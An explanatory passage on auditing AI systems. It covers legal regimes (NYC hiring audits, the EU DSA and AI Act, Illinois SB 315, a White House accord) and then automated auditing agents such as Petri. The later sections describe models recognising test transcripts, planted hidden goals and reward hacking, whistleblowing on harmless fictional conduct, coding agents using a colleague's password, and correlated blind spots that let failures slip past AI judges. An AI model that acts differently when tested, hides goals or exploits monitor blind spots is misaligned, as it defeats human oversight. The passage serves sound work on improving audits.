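In reply to the Comptroller, the department said it saw no evidence of widespread violations. This is weak reassurance, because all 32 companies in the review were on lists of employers that had published audits. The review could not have caught a company that failed to publish a required audit. The department otherwise relied mostly on complaints, which applicants are unlikely to make if they don't know that a tool screened them. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised to ask employers for demonstrations of their tools where appropriate. But it declined to set up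 a process for finding violations that nobody has complained about. Timko and Schmidt, whose firm performs these audits, write that the law allows the department to look for such violations, but Wright and colleagues had read the law as giving it no power to investigate on its own initiative.

### Large platforms in the European Union

Auditors have much stronger rights under the EU's Digital Services Act. The Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit every year. Article 37 entitles the auditor to all relevant data, access to the company's premises and answers to questions. An auditor may not audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row, or have sold it other related services in the year before the audit. For the first audits, which the companies published in late 2024, Meta hired the accounting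 firm EY, TikTok hired KPMG and X hired the consultancy FTI.

The auditors judge the platform's compliance with each of its duties as positive, positive with comments or negative. Two duties directly concern recommendation systems. The platform must explain in its terms and conditions the main factors that determine what users see, and it must offer at least one feed that is not based on a profile of the user. An auditor can confirm both without finding out what the feed promotes, so a positive conclusion on these duties wouldn't show whether X favours its owner's politics.

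A harder duty requires the platform to assess whether its systems create serious risks, for example to elections or children, and to take reasonable steps to reduce them. The EU's detailed rules for these audits include experiments on algorithms among the auditor's methods, so an audit can go well beyond reviewing documents. But the act sets no measurable limit on the risk a feed may create, so the auditor has to judge whether the platform's assessment was thorough and its response reasonable, and competent auditors could disagree.

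Researchers Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt warned in 2021, when the act was still a draft, that a few very large platforms would be the auditors' main customers and could gain influence over them. Daphne Keller, a legal scholar at Stanford, argued in 2024 that compliance audits encourage platforms to concentrate on what they can standardise and count. A platform can easily document how quickly it handles complaints, but speed is weak evidence that it made the right decisions.

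Regulators can investigate a change to a platform's system before the next yearly audit. X switched to its Grok-based feed in January 2026, and that month the European Commission widened an existing investigation of X to cover the new system's risks.

The public gets more from these audits than from New York City's. Within three months of receiving the audit report, a platform must publish it and explain what it will do about the auditor's recommendations. It may remove confidential information from the public version but must send the complete report to the Commission.

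### Self-assessment under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act classifies many uses of AI as "high-risk", including hiring and assessing creditworthiness, so it would cover the invented bank's lending system. The developer of such a system must manage its risks, test its accuracy, make it keep logs and write detailed technical documents. But for hiring and lending, the developer checks its own compliance, and no outsider has to approve the result. The laws of California and New York also rely on developers' own assessments, according to *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Cooley.

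The act requires outside assessment mainly for AI in products, such as many medical devices, that already need it under other EU laws. Some systems that identify people by their faces or other bodily features also need outside assessment if the developer has not fully applied the EU's technical standards. The assessor is a "notified body", an organisation that a government has approved to do these assessments.

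For those biometric systems, the notified body may examine the training data and run its own tests. It may demand the trained model and its parameters only if other reasonable methods have proved insufficient. Government authorities must meet a similar condition to demand the source code of a high-risk system. Lawmakers thus rejected Google's 2021 argument that there would always be better evidence than source code, but they made code a last resort. The public can look up most high-risk systems in an EU database, which contains a short description of each system but not the technical documents.

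None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and lending, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

The EU AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Developers of the most capable models must evaluate them and try to make them misbehave. The act does not require these developers to hire an auditor, but the Commission may evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it may request access to the model, including its source code.

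### Illinois and the frontier developers

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, apply to developers of "frontier" models, the most advanced general-purpose ones. Both laws mainly require large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, and to report serious safety incidents to the state. Advocates also wanted compulsory audits, but neither final law includes them, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

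Illinois became the first state to require AI audits when its governor signed SB 315 in July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The audits begin in 2028. They apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, so a company whose models were all trained with less computing is exempt, however capable those models are.

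The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires an audit of "compliance with the requirements of this Section". That section obliges the company to write a framework, publish it and follow it. The auditor therefore compares the company's conduct with the company's own promises. If the company commits in its framework to testing every new model for its ability to help make biological weapons, the auditor checks whether the company ran those tests and acted on the results. The framework must cover certain topics, but the act doesn't set the level of danger at which the company must hold a model back.

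The act also does not require the auditor to test a model. It grants access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including complete versions of documents the company published with redactions. It does not list the weights among these materials, so an auditor who wanted them would have to argue that the audit needs them. The company may require auditors to read material on its premises and may restrict copying and note-taking.

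The act's scope is also narrow. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could, in a single incident, contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. The risk must also involve weapons, certain crimes or attacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes control. An auditor could therefore find a company compliant even if its chatbot misled millions of people in ways that don't pose a catastrophic risk.

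The rules on reporting are more demanding. The auditor must describe the audit's methods and the kind of information reviewed, name the people involved, disclose conflicts of interest and assess the company's internal controls. These details should help readers distinguish a thorough investigation from a quick look at some documents. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It must also describe and justify each redaction, as far as it can without revealing the redacted information.

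State officials get the redacted copy too. The act exempts any complete report they hold from public-records requests, so its drafters seem to have expected officials to obtain one sometimes. But it gives them no clear right to one. The European Commission is better placed to check whether an auditor's conclusions follow from the evidence.

The company chooses and pays its auditor, but the fee must not depend on the results, and neither party may have a financial interest in the other. The penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). For a company with just over $500 million in revenue, $3 million is about 0.6% of the annual total, and for the largest developers the share is far smaller.

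### The White House accord

At the federal level, outside audits depend on a voluntary pledge. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed an accord with the White House in September 2026, and in December they agreed on dates. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that each company will hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. The companies set no deadline for the auditors to finish.

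The companies have until 31 January 2027 to set minimum internal standards for safety controls, so an auditor may start work a month before there are any standards to check. A company could keep the December promise just by signing a contract with an auditor.

The accord also doesn't define who is qualified to do the work, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, as Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO*. Desai's firm sells such assessments and would benefit from strict qualifications, but the gap is real. Even New York City's hiring rules are more specific about independence. Under ETO AGORA's *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools*, an auditor is not independent if they helped develop, distribute or use the tool, or if they work for or have a financial interest in its vendor or the employer.

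Some states have begun to regulate the auditors themselves. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, by the Transparency Coalition, a group that campaigns for such laws, reports that California will keep a register of AI auditors and forbid anyone not on it to offer AI audits. Another California law directs a state agency to convene working groups on audit standards. Virginia's legislature has ordered a study of how to license auditors.

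### Auditing procedure and auditing behaviour

New York City's auditors measure behaviour, because the impact ratio describes what happened to applicants. The Illinois audits will mainly check whether a company followed its own stated procedures.

Auditors can check a company's procedures more easily than its models' behavior. Suppose a company's framework requires a named executive to approve the results of weapons tests before any model goes on sale. An auditor can compare the dates on the test report, the approval and the release. A second auditor with the same documents would almost certainly agree, whereas two teams that tested a chatbot for deception might not. The finding may also remain useful after the company replaces the model, since it concerns how the company treats every model.

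Procedural audits also create records, because a company that expects an auditor has to keep dated test results and write down who made each decision. Investigators can use those records after an accident, and officials can compare them with the company's public statements. Illinois will prohibit large developers from making materially false statements about whether they follow their frameworks, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

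But a company can follow every step and still sell a harmful system. The bank could promise to compare its approval rates for men and women each year and discuss the result at a board meeting. If the ratio were 0.70 and the board discussed it but changed nothing, the bank would have kept its promise. Companies also have an incentive to write lenient frameworks, because a strict one gives the auditor more chances to find a violation.

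Legally required audits of physical products have missed serious fraud. The German certification company TÜV Rheinland approved the quality system of the French firm Poly Implant Prothèse for years while the firm was secretly filling breast implants with cheap industrial silicone. TÜV Rheinland announced its inspections in advance, and the firm's staff hid the evidence. French health inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010. TÜV Rheinland was working as a notified body, the same type of organisation that will assess some high-risk AI systems. The EU's highest court ruled in 2017 that notified bodies had no general duty to test the implants or make surprise visits, although they had to act on signs that something was wrong.

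Someone also needs to check how the auditor obtained the measurements of a system's behaviour. The New York audits that used random scores reported impact ratios in the required form, and asking where the data came from would have revealed the problem. An auditor of a frontier developer could check both behaviour and procedure by repeating a sample of the company's own safety tests and comparing the results with its records. The auditor would need access to the model, and the Illinois act does not make clear whether auditors are entitled to it.

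Accountants are starting to sell something similar. Desai describes a new service that combines a standard examination of a company's controls with quarterly technical tests of its AI agents, four times as often as any of these laws requires.

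## Can auditing keep pace with the number of AI systems?

Even quarterly tests are slow compared with some AI companies' release schedules. The testing firm Artificial Analysis reported in November 2026 that Google had released its fourth model in seven weeks, or one about every twelve days. METR's study of Anthropic took 11 weeks. If Google kept up its pace, it would release six more models during an 11-week study that began the day a new model came out.

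The study could still be useful, because customers often keep using an old model after a new one appears. Suppose people use a version for L days and the audit takes up the first A of them. The finding is then available for this share of the version's life:

(L − A) / L

When an 11-week audit starts on the day a version is released, its results are available for 79% of the time the version is in use if people use it for a year, but only 8% if the company replaces it after 12 weeks.

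Companies offer each model in many forms, which adds to the number of systems to audit. Suppose a company has three models, keeps two versions of each in service, sells them in five configurations (such as a chatbot, a coding agent and direct access with fewer filters) and supports 20 languages. That makes 3 × 2 × 5 × 20 = 600 combinations, and customers create more when they add their own instructions or retrain a model on their own data. People also use the same model for different purposes. Vadlamani and colleagues point out that teachers planning lessons use a model very differently from programmers, so a single failure rate for everyone could be wrong for both groups. Many of the 600 combinations probably behave alike, but an auditor has to test them to find out which.

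### Who does the work

The leading companies draw on a small group of evaluators. OpenAI named four organisations for its pilot and Anthropic named three, and METR was on both lists. Demand is growing, partly because of the White House accord. Brundage and colleagues say that one of the field's most urgent challenges is to add auditors quickly without lowering quality. They propose an accreditation programme with several tiers and separate specialties.

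Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician, argues that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team. Without one, he told Krywko, "that role can't be audited". An audit of a leading company would then need specialists in training data, model training, computer security and many other fields, and AI companies want to hire the same people.

This argument is convincing for audits of how a company builds its models, but weaker for audits of outcomes. Comparing a bank's approval rates for men and women requires the bank's records and some statistics, not an auditor for every programmer. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditing organisations fill gaps in their expertise by subcontracting or forming consortia. That would let more audits share the same specialists, but it wouldn't increase the number of specialists.

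Recent investigations give some idea of what an audit costs. Apollo's plan to send six people to OpenAI for four months would cost $600,000, assuming $25,000 per person per month, and would assess four claims about one company. METR's investigation at OpenAI took three investigators six days and about $400,000 worth of use of OpenAI's models.

Outsiders give much less attention to the far more numerous systems that rank job applicants, score borrowers, warn doctors or select people for welfare checks. Gerchick and colleagues found an average of about seven audits a month under New York City's hiring law. In the EU, developers of hiring and lending systems will assess their own systems. Journalists did the detailed analysis of Rotterdam's welfare model.

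Scarce experts could reasonably concentrate on the leading models, which have the most users and may have the most dangerous capabilities. But ordinary systems already determine who gets a job interview or a loan, and many of them are easier to audit. A statistician with access to a bank's loan files could measure the gap in approval rates between groups within days. Audits of these systems are probably held back mainly by a lack of access and legal duties, rather than a lack of rare skills.

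### How an auditing agent works

One response to the shortage is to let AI models do much of the auditing. In October 2025, Anthropic released Petri, a free tool that uses one model to question another. Anthropic has used it in assessing every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the UK's AI Security Institute also uses it. Anthropic has since handed Petri's development to the nonprofit Meridian Labs so that it would be independent of any AI company.

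A Petri audit begins when a researcher writes a "seed instruction" of a few sentences. In one built-in seed, the auditor plays a user who is entering a manic episode without realising it, and tests whether the target, the model under audit, will support the user's destructive plans.

The auditor model turns this into a scenario. It invents the user's circumstances, writes the target's standing instructions and sends the first message. When the target replies, the auditor writes the user's next message. If the target tries to use a tool, for example to check a bank balance, the auditor makes up the result. It can go back to an earlier point in the conversation and try a different approach. By default it has up to 30 turns.

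A third model, the judge, then reads the transcript. According to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, the judge scores the target from 1 to 10 on 38 qualities, such as flattery and awareness of being tested, and cites the messages that support each score. Researchers read the transcripts with the most worrying scores. Running the full set of more than 170 seeds typically takes a few hours.

Because each conversation takes so little human effort, researchers can change one detail of a scenario and run it again. In the first Petri study, which covered 14 models, some models tried to report their fictional employers for wrongdoing. When Anthropic varied the scenario, some still did so even when the supposed wrongdoing was plainly harmless, such as putting sugar in sweets. A human team could have found this too, but only by building every version by hand.

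### What a conversation costs

*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports average costs of $0.83 to $1.53 per Petri conversation across four target models, not counting the judge. At those prices, running one conversation for each of the 181 seeds in Petri's second version would cost about $150 to $280. Doing this for each of the 600 combinations in the invented company would cost about $90,000 to $166,000, much less than the assumed cost of Apollo's assignment.

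But conversations that take few resources to produce are often easy to recognise as tests. Ahlqvist and colleagues asked each target model to compare an audit transcript with a real conversation and pick the more realistic one. If a model couldn't tell them apart, it would pick the audit half the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the audit 10% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.8 picked it 2% of the time.

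To improve on this, they had the auditor write several versions of each message, revise them using the target model's criticism and send the most realistic one. The win rates rose to 26% and 7%, but each conversation now cost $19 to $34. Auditing the 600 combinations this way would cost $2.1 million to $3.7 million. When they spent a similar amount on longer audits instead, they found more troubling behaviour, but the conversations were less realistic.

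The time people need to read transcripts also limits the method. The 600 combinations would produce 108,600 transcripts. If the judge flagged 2% of them and a person spent 15 minutes on each flagged transcript, the reading would take about 540 hours, or more than three months of full-time work.

### How much the agents find

In July 2025, Anthropic tested three auditing agents on models with planted problems.

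| Agent's task | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Discover the hidden aim of the model in the Marks game | 13% of single runs, 42% when many agents pooled their findings | Fixed on early guesses |
| Build a test that tells models with a planted behaviour from models without it | 88% of runs | Failed on subtle or rare behaviours |
| Find ten planted behaviours through hundreds of conversations | 7 of 10 | Left many transcripts for people to review |

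The first result may be too favourable, because Anthropic used the same game to develop the agent and to test it. If each run independently had a 13% chance of success, pooling ten runs would give at least one right answer 75% of the time (1 − 0.87¹⁰), but a person or model would still have to recognise it among the wrong ones.

Giving an AI investigator more material does not always help it. In AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues ran Petri on each model with 106 seeds and gave their AI investigator summaries of the 50 most striking conversations. Its success rate was 30.9%, compared with 35.5% for chat alone. With the summaries, it detected models that deferred too much to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, but it detected models with a hidden concern for animal welfare in only 37, down from 60. Investigators that read the summaries questioned the target about a third as often, and many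 pursued ideas from Petri that were unrelated to the planted behaviour. Petri's standard seeds also concentrated on a fairly narrow set of high-stakes situations, so an auditor with other concerns would need to write new seeds.

### False alarms

A detection rate is hard to interpret without a false-alarm rate. AuditBench does not penalize the investigator for wrong guesses. In the sabotage test by Treutlein and colleagues, the auditors accused neither of two harmless models, but two models are too few to estimate a false-alarm rate reliably. If the true rate were p, the chance of no false alarm in two audits would be (1 − p)², which is above 5% for any p below about 78%.

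*Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of how harmful examples in a prompt affect a model's answers, tested an AI judge on a larger sample. It compared Claude Opus 4.8's verdicts with people's on 320 outputs. Claude flagged 85.1% of the outputs that people judged bad and cleared 98.9% of those they judged good. People agreed with 93% of its flags.

That last figure would be far lower for a rare failure. Suppose 100 of 100,000 transcripts contain one. At the same rates, the judge would catch 85 of them, but it would also flag 1.1% of the other 99,900, or about 1,100. About 93% of its flags would be false alarms. The figure was high in the study because roughly 15% of the outputs were bad.

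The judge can also miss far more failures on harder material. An independent rater checked 80 deliberately chosen outputs from later experiments, including borderline cases. The rater confirmed all 14 failures the judge had flagged and found 20 it had missed.

How closely automated scores match a person's depends heavily on which model is the judge. One member of Ahlqvist's team scored 65 transcripts for signs that the target knew it was being tested. The average score of two recent models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, had a correlation of 0.80 with the person's scores, where 1 would be perfect agreement in ranking. For the older GPT-5.4, the correlation was 0.16 to 0.25. Opus 5 also did better when it scored only this quality than when it scored all of Petri's qualities at once, which is Petri's default.

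### The same model with different scores

The results of an automated audit depend on the auditor as well as the target. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) used Petri to look for "reward hacking", which here meant using unintended workarounds to complete impossible programming tasks. They changed only the background material they gave the auditor.

When the auditor was given a real software project to use, the average score for one pair of auditor and target fell from 4.8 to 1.3 on the ten-point scale. When the auditor was given records of the target's behaviour on a related benchmark, another pair's score rose from 1.7 to 6.1. A summary of the benchmark, without the records, was enough to produce most of that increase. The higher scores could still be accurate, since the summary may have shown the auditor how to provoke the behaviour. But a regulator that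 set a maximum score would also have to specify the auditor, its materials and the judge. The three judges in this study agreed only moderately, at 0.63 to 0.75 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

Meridian Labs' *Running Audits* advises users to compare differences between runs rather than rely on absolute scores, and to discard runs in which the auditor itself failed. Such comparisons may be enough for a company choosing between two models, but they don't show whether the better one is safe.

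Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, tried to reduce the auditor's influence by starting from 100 real, public sessions between programmers and coding agents. They cut each session off partway and let an auditor continue it. In one scenario, the agent's own password failed and a colleague's password was in a nearby file. A judge found these continuations about as realistic as the original sessions, and clearly more realistic than Petri scenarios written from scratch.

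In 900 such audits of three models, the share showing the unwanted behaviour ranged from 1% to 94%, depending mainly on the scenario. Each model did worst in a different scenario, so an auditor who used only one would have ranked the models wrongly for the other two. The method is cheap and needs no private data, but it requires public records of similar work, which exist for programming but mostly not for banking or medicine.

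### Shared blind spots

Vadlamani and colleagues ask who audits the auditor when the auditor is an AI model. The worry is that models learn from similar data, so the auditor may never test what the target does badly, and the judge may not recognise the failures. The set-up in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) is especially open to this objection because Claude Sonnet 4.6 served as both auditor and judge.

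Adding a second judge helps less if the two make the same mistakes. Suppose each misses a share m of failures, and their misses have a correlation of ρ. The share that both miss is

m² + ρ × m × (1 − m)

If each judge misses 15% of failures and their misses are independent, only 2.3% of failures get past both. If the misses have a correlation of 0.5, 8.6% get past both, and if the correlation is 1, the second judge catches nothing the first one missed.

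Real models share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more correlated between accurate models and between models from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, so the problem may grow as models improve. Using models from different companies does not remove the problem. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), two kinds of AI judge, from several vendors, tended to be wrong on the same cases.

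Defenders of automated auditing can reply that these blind spots can be measured. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) used auditor models from two companies and judge models from three, which at least exposes errors that only one company's models make. Agreement between the models proves less, because *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) shows that models can share a consistent error without producing any contradiction. Planting behaviours in a model solves that problem, since researchers then know the right answer and can count what every auditor missed, but only for behaviours that somebody thought of planting.

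Human spot checks can find failures that the judges miss, provided that people also read transcripts that no judge flagged, which Ahlqvist's team left out of its comparison. By the rule of three, if a person reads 300 randomly chosen unflagged transcripts and finds no failure, probably fewer than 1% of all unflagged transcripts contain one. Among 100,000 unflagged transcripts, that could still mean almost 1,000 failures. Spot checks are therefore a poor way to measure rare blind spots, though they work well for common ones. They fail altogether if the human reader can't recognise the problem either.

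### Auditing the shared part once

Many products rely on the same model, so an auditor could examine it once for all of them. Suppose 50 banks use the same lending model and a full audit takes 40 working days. Doing a full audit at every bank would take 2,000 working days. Auditing the model once, then spending three days per bank checking its cut-off and applicants, would take 190.

The saving comes from examining each bank's system in less depth. A three-day check may miss a harmful interaction between the model and one bank's other software. The Epic sepsis model's results varied between hospitals, which also shows why the local check can't be a formality. And if the shared audit misses a flaw, all 50 banks are exposed to it. If any one audit had a 30% chance of finding the flaw, at least one of 50 independent audits would almost certainly find it, while a single shared audit would have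 a 70% chance of missing it.

### Ranking systems by risk

Legislators in the EU and Illinois already require more scrutiny of riskier AI systems. This focuses effort on the systems whose failure would do the most harm, but those ranked low may get no outside check. Someone must also rank the systems before they are audited, often relying on the developer's description.

Regulators could reserve some audits for systems chosen at random. If they can audit 50 of 1,000 systems a year, they might choose the 40 that look riskiest and draw ten at random from the other 960. If 5% of those 960 have a serious fault, the ten audits have a 40% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.95¹⁰). The regulators would give up ten audits of systems that look riskier to learn whether their ranking works, and developers would know that even a low-ranked system could be audited.

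### Letting findings expire

Brundage and colleagues propose that audit findings lapse when a system changes, which would require auditors to keep checking. They suggest matching the type of check to the speed of change: occasional deep studies of things that change slowly, such as a company's safety culture, new reviews after a major release or serious incident, and automated monitoring of whatever changes daily.

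It is hard to decide which changes to a system should cancel an audit finding. If every change does, a company that updates its model weekly will never have a valid audit. If only major changes do, a small one may alter the system's behaviour while the old finding stays in force. A company could also make a trivial change to cancel an unfavourable finding. Regulators could prevent this by letting favourable findings lapse automatically but keeping unfavourable ones in force until the company shows that it has fixed the problem.

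Automated monitoring can help auditors decide when a finding should lapse, but frequent tests produce frequent false alarms. If the bank checks its approval gap every day with a test that wrongly reports a change 5% of the time, and the results are independent from day to day, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days is 79%. A test with a daily error rate of 0.1% would cut that chance to 3%, but would take longer to detect a modest fall in the approval rate for women.
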